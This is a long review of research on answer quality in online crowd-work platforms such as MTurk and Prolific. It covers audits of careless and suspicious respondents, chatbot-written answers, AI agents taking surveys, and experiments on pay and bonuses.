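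In June 2020 the team paid 1,503 people 75 cents each for a 15-minute survey, with no minimum approval rate. In July it paid 409 people 35 cents each for a five-minute survey and restored the 95% minimum. By the 2018 definition, 38% of the June sample and 27% of the July sample were suspect. The July figure, which is the fair comparison with 2018, had hardly changed, but the reasons for suspicion had changed a great deal. The share of respondents with suspicious addresses had halved to about 10%, after Amazon began to demand identity documents from US workers and monitor their connections. The share with two or more improbable traits had risen from 6% to 21%. One respondent in five claimed to use a prosthetic, up from fewer than one in twenty.

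Respondents who reported belonging to a gang and having an artificial limb may not have been joking, since someone who ticks boxes at random can also give those answers. But more than 14% of respondents in each of the two 2020 samples admitted that they usually gave humorous or inaccurate answers to surveys, compared with 8.8% in 2018, so some of the increase was probably deliberate.

Both 2020 surveys also asked for the day's date. About 17% of respondents in July and 20% in June put the day before the month, which is unusual in the United States, and another 4% to 5% wrote nothing that resembled a date. Counting all of these people as suspect raises the July rate to roughly 35% and the June rate to nearly 50%. These are upper bounds, because some immigrants keep the date format they grew up with.

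Experienced workers did much better. Among people who said they had completed more than 1,000 tasks, about 10% met the broadest definition in July and nearly 18% in June. These task counts are self-reported, and people who give false answers to other questions may also lie about their work history. If the counts are accurate, the result fits poorly with the simplest version of the lemons theory, in which the workers who stay are the bad ones. It fits better with bad answers coming mainly from newcomers or new accounts, although it does not show how many good workers had already left. In July, the most experienced workers also finished 38% faster than those who had completed 500 to 1,000 tasks, and people who take many surveys may learn to guess what a researcher hopes to find.

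### How bad answers weaken an experiment

The June 2020 survey included an experiment on political bias. Respondents read that US unemployment had fallen from 5.0% to 4.8% in 2016. Half read that this happened while Barack Obama was president, and half that it happened while Republicans controlled Congress. People tend to judge economic news more favorably when their own party gets the credit. Crediting a respondent's own party raised assessments by 12.5 percentage points among respondents with no warning signs and by 5.3 points among the 579 suspect respondents. On a parallel question about inflation, the effect was 9.1 points in the first group and not detectable in the second.

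Averaged over both questions, the effect in the full sample was 28% weaker than among the unflagged respondents. A researcher would need nearly twice as many respondents to have the same chance of detecting the weaker effect (1/0.72² ≈ 1.9).

The general relationship is simple. Suppose a share *f* of respondents react only *r* times as strongly as the others. The measured effect is then

1 − *f*(1 − *r*)

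times the effect among the others. If the bad respondents click at random, *r* is zero and the effect shrinks by exactly their share of the sample. In Kennedy and colleagues' August 2018 survey, *f* was 0.167 and the suspicious respondents reacted about 0.28 times as strongly to the treatments as everybody else. The formula gives 0.88, close to the 0.87 that the team measured. Its conclusions from the experiment stayed the same with or without those respondents. Joke answers could do more harm than random ones, because people who choose the funniest option may push a result in one direction. The 2020 data showed no sign of that.

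### Fourteen valid people out of 529

The most alarming figure in this literature comes from Webb and Tangney (2022), who ran a mental-health questionnaire on MTurk and judged only 14 of 529 respondents, or 2.6%, to be valid. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) wrote a reply that sets out how the other 515 disappeared:

| Reason for exclusion | People lost |
|---|---|
| Not eligible for the study | 193 |
| Failed a quiz on the consent form | 136 |
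| Did not complete it | 60 |
| Failed attention checks | 16 |
| Response time | 47 |
| Unusual answers to open-ended questions | 77 |

These losses add up to 529, which would leave nobody, so the list must count some people twice or contain an error. This doesn't change the main point. The first two rows contain 329 people who never took part in the study, and another 44 of those in the third row gave up partway. Cuskley and Sulik argue that a laboratory would not count a volunteer it had turned away at the door as a bad participant. Without those 373 people, 156 are left, and 14 out of 156 is 9%, more than triple the original valid share.

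That is still very low, and Cuskley and Sulik blame the study's design. The questionnaire took up to 50 minutes, though they consider 20 a reasonable maximum online, and they estimate that it paid about $6. Respondents had to write at least twenty sentences describing themselves. Webb and Tangney rejected answers that were odd or resembled other people's, but Cuskley and Sulik point out that several respondents in their early twenties might honestly write that they will get married or buy a car. A 40% failure rate on the consent quiz is within the range that earlier studies found for people who sign forms in person.

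A second reply, *Too Anecdotal to Be True?*, also attributes the result to choices that Webb and Tangney made. Webb and Tangney had conceded in their article that they were not assessing MTurk data in general, though many readers thought they were. The replies make a strong case against using 2.6% as an estimate for the marketplace, but Cuskley and Sulik themselves accept an estimate that about 40% of unfiltered MTurk workers gave data of unacceptable quality.

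### The same survey on several platforms

The rate of junk answers seems to depend on where a survey is posted as well as on task design. In the political scientists' audit, which used only IP addresses, about 18% of responses looked suspicious in two MTurk studies from 2015, compared with about 4% in a survey from the same year on a commercial panel, whose operator recruits and keeps track of its members. On another panel, Lucid, the figure was around 2% in 2019 and 2020.

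The largest comparison, *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021), tested about 4,000 people from MTurk, CloudResearch, Prolific and two commercial panels. Three of its five authors worked for Prolific and so had a stake in the result. One of them, Gordon (2021), wrote in a company post that Prolific was so confident in its participants that it "decided to test" them against its rivals'. The paper reported considerable differences, especially in comprehension, attention and dishonesty. An early version described the use of other platforms as a possible "misuse of scarce research budgets".

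Within weeks, CloudResearch's staff objected in *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) that the Prolific team had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters. The Prolific team then added a second study with the filters on, and later corrected that study's dishonesty results for female participants. According to the published erratum, people on MTurk were still more likely to be dishonest than people on Prolific or CloudResearch.

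In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave the same survey, estimated to take eight minutes, to about 500 people from each of five sources. Workers on MTurk, CloudResearch and Prolific were paid 96 cents and needed 100 completed surveys and a 95% approval rate to take part. Qualtrics, a survey-software company that also finds respondents, set its own rewards. The fifth group were students, who received course credit. None of the platforms funded the study, and the paper's funding statement lists only a grant from a research laboratory.

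Respondents counted as high-quality only if they failed at most one of five attention checks and took at least three minutes. They also had to leave a sensible comment or none, share no worker ID, IP address or map location with anyone else, and say at the end that their data should be used.

| Source | High-quality respondents | Cost of each one |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 67.9% | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch | 62.0% | $2.00 |
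| Qualtrics | 53.2% | $8.17 |
| Students | 52.8% | none |
| MTurk | 26.4% | $4.36 |

The students' figure is not quite comparable, because the researchers did not apply the IP and location tests to people on one campus. CloudResearch also had an advantage, because its filters blocked duplicate IP addresses and suspicious locations, which are close to things the study scored. But MTurk also did worse on measures that those filters don't check. When respondents were later asked which of three short videos they had watched, 52% on MTurk chose correctly, compared with 82% on CloudResearch and 83% on Prolific.

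The CloudResearch sample is the most interesting for the lemons theory because its respondents were also MTurk workers. CloudResearch posted the survey on MTurk and let in only workers from its approved list. The task, payment and marketplace were the same, but the share of good respondents was more than twice as high as in the other MTurk sample. Evidently, some good workers had stayed on the site. A requester who knew who they were, or paid a firm that did, could still hire them, much like the employers with private knowledge in Ipeirotis's model.

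### How definitions and denominators change the rate

The table shows several of these results, all from MTurk. If an audit has two rows, both describe the same people.

| Audit | What counted as bad | Counted out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kittur and colleagues, first version | Useless comment | 210 ratings | 48.6% |
| Same | Useless comment, or under a minute | 210 ratings | 58.6% |
| Kittur and colleagues, second version | Useless comment | 277 ratings | 2.5% |
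| Bernstein and colleagues | Ungrammatical correction | 62 distinct suggestions | 45% |
| Webster | At least one poor answer in four | 343 people | 86% |
| Kennedy and colleagues, August 2018 | Failed one of five checks | 576 people | 6.8% |
| Same | Suspicious address | 576 people | 16.7% |
| Political scientists' audit, July 2020 | Suspicious address or two improbable traits | 409 people | 27% |
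| Same | The above, or an unusual or missing date | 409 people | about 35% |
| Webb and Tangney | Failed any of six criteria | 529 who responded | 97.4% |
| Same | Failed a later criterion | 156 who were eligible and did not give up | 91% |
| Douglas and colleagues | Meaningless closing comment | 500 people | 17.8% |
| Same | Fell short on any requirement | 500 people | 73.6% |

The last pair shows how quickly requirements add up. Nearly half of Douglas and colleagues' MTurk respondents shared a map location with someone else, and nearly half declined to vouch for their own data. Either was enough to put a respondent in the 73.6%, though both are debatable signs of a bad answer. Kennedy and colleagues warn that location services can assign the same coordinates to people in different places, and a respondent who admits to having been distracted is at least being honest.

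The rows on comments and failed checks come closest to measuring low-quality responses in the narrow sense, and their rates range from 2.5% to 48.6%. The rate of suspicious addresses mostly measures false identity, which matters only for some tasks.

### Change over time

Because definitions matter so much, a trend is believable only if the same survey is repeated with the same rules. In *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues (2023) ran a survey four times, with small changes after the first. They asked US workers with 95% approval about who should control material on social media. They discarded responses with too many faults, such as nonsense answers, skipped questions, wrong answers to reading questions or a completion time below six and a half minutes.

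| Date | Rate | Discarded responses |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 2.4% | 6 of 250 |
| April 2018 | 5.2% | 26 of 500 |
| February 2019 | 12.4% | 62 of 500 |
| June 2022 | 88.8% | 222 of 250 |

The ratings also deteriorated. In 2013, the average scores for 25 statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, spanned more than four points. In the uncleaned 2022 data, they all fell between 4.54 and 5.18, as if respondents had mildly agreed with everything.

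This is the only series here that gets worse at every measurement. The rate rose by less than three points in the first four and a half years, then by 76 points over the next three and a third years, with no measurements in between. The 2022 figure also comes from a single batch, which workers completed in about two hours on a Monday afternoon. Marshall and colleagues saw signs that some workers had collaborated or that one person had controlled several accounts, so the 250 responses may come from far fewer than 250 people.

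Other evidence suggests that the rate of junk answers jumped at times and then partly fell back. About 18% of responses came from suspicious addresses in the two studies from 2015, compared with 20% in August 2018 and 10% in July 2020. *An MTurk Crisis?* (Chmielewski and Kucker, 2020) tracked answers to a personality questionnaire over four years. According to Douglas and colleagues' summary, it found that incoherent and inconsistent answers had become more common since 2015. In June 2021, Gureckis noted new complaints that quality had dropped in recent months.

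Marshall and colleagues also explain the collapse differently from the theory. They attribute it to workers with weak English, not to a rise in bad faith. Some of these workers wrote ungrammatical but original answers, and others pasted in text from web searches. Such answers were almost absent from the team's surveys between 2010 and 2013, which suggests that new people had arrived, or at least that new people were using old accounts.

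A change in who was answering also fits what is known about individual workers. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed nine million MTurk annotations and found that each worker's accuracy stayed fairly constant over weeks or months of the same task. Those were labelling tasks, and people who answer surveys may behave differently. But if workers seldom change, a rising rate of bad answers means the mix of workers has changed. A pool of 90 careful and 10 careless workers becomes 25% careless if 60 of the careful ones leave, as in the lemons story, or if 20 careless ones join and nobody leaves. An audit of the answers would give the same rate in both cases.

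## Rates of AI-written answers since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the collapse that Marshall and colleagues measured on MTurk, so chatbots cannot have caused it. They did make bad answers harder to recognise, because a chatbot can write a tidy paragraph that answers the question, while text copied from a web search seldom fits it exactly.

An AI-written paragraph may carry no information about the worker. Suppose a worker pastes an article into a chatbot and asks how its writer could improve it. The reply depends on the article and the wording of the request, so another worker who sent the same request would get much the same reply. Less information is lost if the worker writes his own opinion and only asks the chatbot to correct the grammar, but the researcher usually cannot tell which happened.

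### Three ways to measure AI use

A text classifier is a program that learns from examples of human and AI writing, then estimates the probability that a new text came from an AI. It makes errors in both directions. Suppose AI wrote a share *p* of the texts, and the classifier catches a share *s* of those but wrongly flags a share *f* of the human ones. It will then flag

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

of the total. With *s* at 97% and *f* at 3%, it flags 34.3% when the true share is a third, which is nearly right. When the true share is 1%, it flags 3.9%, and three quarters of the flagged texts are human. A researcher who knows *s* and *f* can work back to *p*, but both change with the task and the chatbot.

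Keystroke and paste logs record what a worker types, copies and pastes on the survey page. They can show that a paragraph came from somewhere else, but not who wrote it, because some people draft answers in another program or paste phrases from the instructions. The logs also miss AI text entered in ways they don't record.

The third method is to ask workers whether they used a chatbot. Those who did may deny it, especially if they expect to lose their pay, and people who click at random will sometimes say yes when they did not use one.

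### The summarising task of 2023

The first widely quoted estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), for which Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They took the task from an older study of how information gets lost when people retell it, so even a good chatbot summary would have been useless to that study. Off-the-shelf detectors did badly. GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that the team had made with ChatGPT. The team therefore trained its own classifier on the older study's human summaries and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. In tests, it was right at least 97% of the time.

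The team collected 46 usable summaries from 44 workers. The classifier gave 21 of them (46%) at least an even chance of being AI-written, and 15 (33%) a chance of at least 98%. The published range runs between these two figures. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 20% to 45%. The keystroke logs gave the classifier some support, because none of the five summaries typed without pasting reached the stricter 98% cut-off. But workers had pasted something into the other 41, often sentences from the abstract, so counting every summary with pasted text as AI-written would have given a rate of 89%.

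In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, including two Prolific employees, gave the same task to Prolific workers. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), they estimated that workers had used AI for about a third of 161 summaries. They then randomly assigned another 720 workers to nine versions of the task. They asked some workers not to use ChatGPT and others to use their own words. For some, they also made copying harder by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste.

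To measure AI use, the team ran a classifier, asked workers afterwards, and looked for two strict signs: an impossibly fast finish or traces of ChatGPT's web page in pasted text. The table shows four of the nine groups, with figures from Veselovsky and colleagues' 2023 preprint of the study.

| Version of the task | Classifier | Workers' admissions | Strict signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
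| Direct request | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Copy and paste disabled | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

Each group had about 80 workers. In the unrestricted group, the rate was 27.6%, 15.8% or 10.9%, depending only on how it was measured. A direct request cut admissions by four fifths but barely changed the classifier's estimate, which suggests it mostly made workers less willing to admit using AI. Disabling copy and paste also removed one of the strict signs, so the 0.0% does not mean nobody used AI. The drop in the classifier's estimate from 27.6% to 15.8% is the best evidence that the two measures together reduced AI use. The indirect request had no detectable effect. Across all nine groups, 31 workers showed a strict sign, and only 11 of them admitted using ChatGPT.

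### Surveys and keystroke logs

In a survey of Prolific participants by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), 34% said they had used AI to help with open-ended questions. Zulkey (2024), in an article for Stanford's business school, described this as a third of online survey takers. The 34% is a share of people, and the share of answers that involve a chatbot could be far lower.

In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, a study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) reported a still higher figure. On a page with one open-ended question, 45% of their Prolific participants copied or pasted. Some of the answers plainly came from a chatbot, such as one containing the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". In their 2025 preprint, Rilla and colleagues described up to 45% of submissions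 as evidently AI-mediated, but in the published version they wrote only that the copying and pasting suggested potential cases. The 45% is best read as an upper limit on chatbot use that involved copying or pasting. In the main study that followed, the team blocked copying and pasting and added several tests for bots, and only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) examined keystroke logs from three Prolific studies run between May and July 2025, with 928 participants in total. They flagged anyone who had pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer, then compared each flagged participant's keystrokes with the final text to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of the participants had submitted text that looked like the work of a chatbot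 or another person, even though the team had taken steps to deter this.

Those participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so a filter that removed low scorers would have kept them. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, and their questionnaire answers were less consistent. In the team's simulations, this much undetected AI use shrank an experiment's effect by 10% and raised the required sample size by up to 30%. The effect would shrink by about as much if the 9% had not reacted to the experiment at all.

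Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They paid $1.25 for a five-minute questionnaire about drones and privacy, and required US residence and an approval rate above 98%. They flagged people as chatbot users if they had copied survey text and pasted in outside text, had pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on MTurk.

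Both samples are small. Four people out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. On MTurk, 41% of respondents had closely related IP addresses, so the 49 accounts may not have belonged to 49 independent people. The gap between the platforms is still far too large to be due to chance, and it fits the earlier audits, in which MTurk did worse than Prolific on measures unrelated to AI.

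### ChatGPT histories

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) came closest to observing AI use directly. The researchers obtained ChatGPT histories and Prolific records from 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They looked for messages sent while a Prolific task was open, then used an AI model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. In a test on 100 tasks, the model's judgment matched a human's in 88. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 7,100 (1.0%) involved such help.

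Yet 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. The two figures are compatible because the average worker had sent in about 1,750 submissions, of which 17 were AI-assisted. 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.4%.

The 1% could be too low, since three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the team did not collect. People with the most to hide may also have declined to share their histories, although they were originally asked for them in an unrelated study. The figure could also be too high, because the sample included only weekly ChatGPT users, who probably use it on studies more than other workers do.

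Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, whether or not they used ChatGPT. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a Prolific study. The others took a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which. Only some of the lists included the statement about AI, and the difference in average count between lists with and without it estimates the share of people who had used AI. That estimate was 14.2%, not significantly higher than 11.3%, so there was no clear sign that people had lied when asked directly.

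### Why one platform has so many rates

The main estimates for Prolific alone run from 1% to 68%.

| Study | Task | What counted as AI use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summarising a medical abstract | Classifier's estimate | 33–35% of summaries |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Open-ended survey questions | Own admission | 34% of people |
| Rilla and colleagues | One open-ended question | Any copying or pasting | 45% of people |
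| Asher and colleagues | Three studies, with deterrents | Text the person could not have typed | About 9% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | Five-minute survey | Repeated pasting, or own admission | 8% of people |
| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | Any past study | Own admission, or list experiment | 11–14% of people |
| Same, chat histories | Any study in the period | ChatGPT supplied part of an answer, at least once | 68% of weekly users |
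| Same, chat histories | Any study in the period | ChatGPT supplied part of an answer | 1% of submissions |

Much of the spread comes from what each team counted. The share of people who have ever used a chatbot rises as they do more tasks, but the share of submissions written with one may not. The tasks also differed. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, whereas many of the submissions in the chat-history study were probably ordinary questionnaires that take little writing.

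Sehgal and colleagues found no trend over more than three years, so the table's figures of a third in 2023 and 1% in 2026 do not show a decline. The higher figure is still a concern for researchers who need summaries, while those who run a mixed set of short surveys can expect a rate nearer the lower one.

The two MTurk estimates are harder to reconcile in this way. Workers have less reason to use a chatbot for a short opinion survey than for a summarising task, yet the rate in the 2025 survey was about twice that in the 2023 summarising task. Probably either chatbot use on MTurk had grown or the remaining workers were more inclined to cheat, but the samples, each of fewer than 50 people, are too small to show which.

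### Answers that resemble one another

AI-written answers can meet a requester's standard of quality and still poorly represent what people think. The Prolific summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the key terms from the original abstract, compared with 31% for the human summaries. They were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity, compared with 27.1% for the human summaries.

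Xu and Malkin found the same pattern in a survey. One question asked respondents whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 respondents suspected of using AI chose a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing and five who chose Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153. The others more often named someone they knew, such as a dead relative. When asked how drone operators should treat their data, 11% of the suspected AI users wanted it deleted, compared with 30% of the others. The suspected AI users' answers were also longer, covered more themes and were more similar in wording.

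Some of these differences may reflect the platforms, since 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on MTurk, while 145 of the other 153 respondents were on Prolific. The suspected users also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct against 91%), although every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. Presumably, many had used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves.

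Similar answers also make a sample look larger than it is. If the errors in any two of *n* ratings have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. Twenty ratings with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. The usual remedy of asking more people does little good if they all consult the same chatbot.

### Less AI use without better answers

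Sehgal and colleagues found that requesters approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for other submissions. Some requesters may have allowed AI, but requesters also approved all 60 AI-assisted submissions for which the chat history showed that AI was banned and the records showed a payment decision. If requesters reject 0.4% of AI-written answers to a task that pays $1.25, the worker's expected loss is half a cent, so using a chatbot is worthwhile even if it saves only a moment's effort.

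Making chatbots harder to use does not make careless workers careful. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 people on MTurk. They estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI, compared with 83.7% in the unrestricted survey, though they had to judge this by different signs. But 29% gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question, or "traffic jam" when asked about rules for combining data. On Prolific, 50 people promised to answer without AI and none were flagged, but the drop from 8% was too small to rule out chance.

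In the summarising experiment, the direct request not to use ChatGPT lowered the share of key terms that workers kept, and none of the restrictions made the summaries significantly more varied. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that workers who read the request became reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract. These weaker summaries may be better for a study of how people summarise, because people rather than ChatGPT wrote more of them, but they would be worse for a company that just wants good summaries.

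### What researchers notice

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed were AI-written. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. These figures don't show what share of answers were AI-written, and researchers who never looked for such answers would not have reported any. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in part of the survey.

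The 44 relied mainly on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, and 28 of them named each. Speed is a doubtful clue. In the summarising experiment, workers who admitted using ChatGPT finished 22% faster than the others. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the rest, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

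Nearly all of the 44 researchers had expected AI use, and 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning or attention checks. When they found suspect answers, 57% excluded them, 27% kept them with a label and 14% kept some without special treatment. Some researchers did more than one. About 39% rejected submissions, so some workers lost pay because of a reader's impression of their style.

### Fully automated respondents

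An AI agent that can operate a web browser could in principle take a survey with no human involved. In November 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that he had built such an agent and that it gave coherent answers and passed standard quality checks. In his abstract, which appears in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he called the threat "potentially existential" and argued that researchers could no longer assume that a coherent response came from a person.

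Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood had shown what an agent could do with a single survey, not that agents were taking surveys on real platforms. To do that at scale, agents would need accounts with believable histories and would have to avoid detection across many studies. The letter also criticised Westwood for withholding his code. One of its five authors worked for Prolific and another had advised the company. The journal that had published Westwood's article rejected the letter.

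Researchers who have looked for AI agents have found few outside MTurk. Xu and Malkin found none among their 250 respondents in 2025, before such tools were widely available. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a March 2026 study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues that found virtually no Prolific respondents with the server addresses typical of agents. In the largest search, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11% to 16% on MTurk and 1% or less everywhere else. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots, because they were poor, while real agents that the team ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

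Prolific funded that search, and the team used the company's own detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool flagged all 125 test surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood, who had declined to join the study, pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said that outsiders could not verify the result because they had no access to the tool. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), cited the search in *The AI agent debate in online research*, an open letter in which he also promoted the company's bot checks and its promise to refund twice the cost of any response from an agent.

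A university team, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), has since run an audit with published materials, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave their tests to 211 people in person to learn how often humans fail. Of these people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests, while every commercial agent with simple instructions did. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific (not significantly different from the in-person group), between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other sources, and 41% on MTurk. These failures can include people who pasted in a chatbot's answer as well as agents, which may be why the rates are higher than in Prolific's search. One agent escaped detection, but its designer knew the tests in advance, and using it to complete a survey that paid $1 cost $6.23.

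Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk workers approved of it much more than people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the team removed everyone who had failed a test. The team took this as evidence that AI responses can shift a survey's result. But some of those removed may have used chatbots and sincerely seen nothing wrong with it.

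## Experiments on pay and reputation

An audit can show how many answers are bad, but not whether careful workers have left or careless ones have joined. Experiments that randomly vary pay or information can get closer to the cause. If crowd work is a market for lemons, higher pay should attract better workers, and credible information about quality should raise good workers' earnings.

### Better workers or more effort

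When a requester pays more and gets better work, the higher pay may have attracted better workers or made the same workers try harder. Hassairi (2016), in *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages*, separated the two effects with an experiment that changed each worker's pay from one day to the next.

About 1,800 workers in the United States took an image-tagging job that ran on MTurk for six days. For each task, workers typed keywords for five images and marked whether each image suited a general audience. The researchers included some unpleasant images to learn how much extra pay people want for disagreeable work. Each day, software randomly set each worker's rate between 5 and 50 cents a task. Workers could do up to 50 tasks a day or none, and they did not know they were in an experiment.

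For each worker, Hassairi had the pay on a given day, which was set at random, and the lowest pay at which that worker did any tasks, a proxy for the least the worker would accept. Suppose Ann works when the pay is 10 cents and again when it is 40 cents. If her work is better at 40 cents, the higher pay probably made her try harder. Ben turns the job down at 10 cents and works only at 40. If his work is better than Ann's when both earn 40 cents, the day's pay cannot explain the difference, so Ben is probably the better worker.

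The study measured quality by how many of the five images in a task a worker classified the same way as the researchers. Across 41,963 tasks, quality rose with both the day's pay and the lowest pay a worker accepted, but about twice as steeply with the lowest pay accepted (a coefficient of 0.189, against 0.089 for the day's pay). Both pay figures enter the analysis as logarithms, so doubling the day's pay was associated with about 0.06 more correct classifications per task, and doubling the lowest pay accepted with about 0.13. In Hassairi's preferred version of the analysis, the gap is wider, with coefficients of 0.155 for the lowest pay accepted and 0.037 for the day's pay.

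This supports the assumption that workers who hold out for higher pay also do better work, which the lemons argument depends on and Horton and Chilton's wage estimates did not settle. But the support is weaker than it looks. Daily pay was random, but the lowest pay each worker accepted depended on which days they chose to work, and the average worker took part on fewer than two of the six days. Someone who worked only once, at 40 cents, is recorded as having a minimum of 40 cents even if he would have accepted 5 cents. Because his pay that day and his recorded minimum are identical, the method cannot separate effort from ability in his case.

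The result also depends on workers who did many tasks. When Hassairi averaged each worker's results so that these workers no longer dominated, the coefficient was 0.234 for the lowest pay accepted and −0.234 for the day's pay. For a worker who only ever saw one rate, the two cancel out, so higher pay was not associated with better work. On workers' first tasks, neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Hassairi attributes the odd results to changes in behaviour over time that these versions of the analysis cannot capture. The measure of quality was also crude, because anyone who called every image suitable got full marks on a batch with no unpleasant ones, and honest people can disagree about what is unsuitable.

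Hassairi also tested the threat of rejection. Workers saw an advertised approval rate that averaged either 56% or 93%, although the team paid for all the work. Workers shown the lower rate did slightly better work in one version of the analysis, but the rate made no difference in the preferred version. Hassairi suspects that the threat was weak because nobody received a rejection.

In an earlier experiment by Guiteras and Jack in rural Malawi, by contrast, people who demanded higher pay were less productive. One explanation is that the men had better-paid alternatives that called for different skills. Online, too, a programmer may refuse to work for 10 cents and still be no better than anyone else at sorting photographs. The correlation between the quality of people's work and their alternatives probably varies with the task.

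### More work at the same quality

*Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) found that MTurk workers who were paid more did more tasks but did them no better. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money did not motivate them to do better work. In the Penn Gazette article *The "Dark Matter" of Social Interaction*, Watts uses these data to question whether higher salaries improve performance at all, with bankers and teachers as examples. The data are weak evidence about either profession because they come from online tasks that paid a few cents each.

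A later experiment measured both response quality and whether workers returned. In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) recruited 359 US workers on MTurk for a half-hour survey and invited them to repeat it several weeks later. The first survey paid 50 cents, $1 or $2, and the second paid the same, twice as much or four times as much. This created nine groups of about 40 people, who could earn between $1 and $10 in total.

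Pay strongly affected whether people returned. In the group offered 50 cents for each survey, 7 of 40 people (18%) took the second one, compared with 28 of 40 (70%) in the group offered $2 for the first and $8 for the second. Pay had no significant effect on how many attention checks people passed in either survey, though the average in the first was 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. The only sign of better answers was that people with higher initial pay answered the personality questions more consistently across the two surveys. This could be measured only among those who returned, so it could reflect either more effort or a different mix of people.

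Auer and colleagues posted the groups one after another between January and May, so differences between those periods could have affected the comparison. Because the advertisement stated both payments, the study is also a rough test of the lemons theory, which predicts that an offer of $10 would attract more careful people than an offer of $1. The attention checks did not detect such a difference.

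The study also provides limited evidence on whether better workers leave sooner. People who returned had done no better on the first survey's attention checks than people who did not, and they had given slightly longer runs of identical answers. The longer runs are consistent with the theory, but the correlation is only 0.11 and pools all nine groups, so it cannot show whether low pay in particular drove careful people away.

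### Bonuses tied to quality

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues tried to work out why earlier experiments had produced conflicting results. In their first test, 1,000 MTurk workers proofread an article to which the researchers had added 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone accepted the task for 50 cents before learning of any bonus, so the different incentives offered to each group could not affect who chose to take part.

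One group of workers received no bonus, another received an extra $1 whatever they did, and a third received the extra $1 only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Both bonuses raised the number of mistakes found by 1.3 on average. The conditional bonus cost less because many workers missed the target. Workers in that group received an average of 97 cents in total, compared with $1.50 when everybody got the bonus.

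It is less obvious why an unconditional bonus should improve anyone's work. To find out, the team promised half of the workers their base pay if they found a single mistake. Among people with no bonus, this guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5. Ho and colleagues concluded that workers normally treat a fixed payment as conditional, because they think a requester may reject poor work. In their model, a worker chooses the level of quality *q* that maximises

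*p* · Pr(base | *q*) + *b* · Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*).

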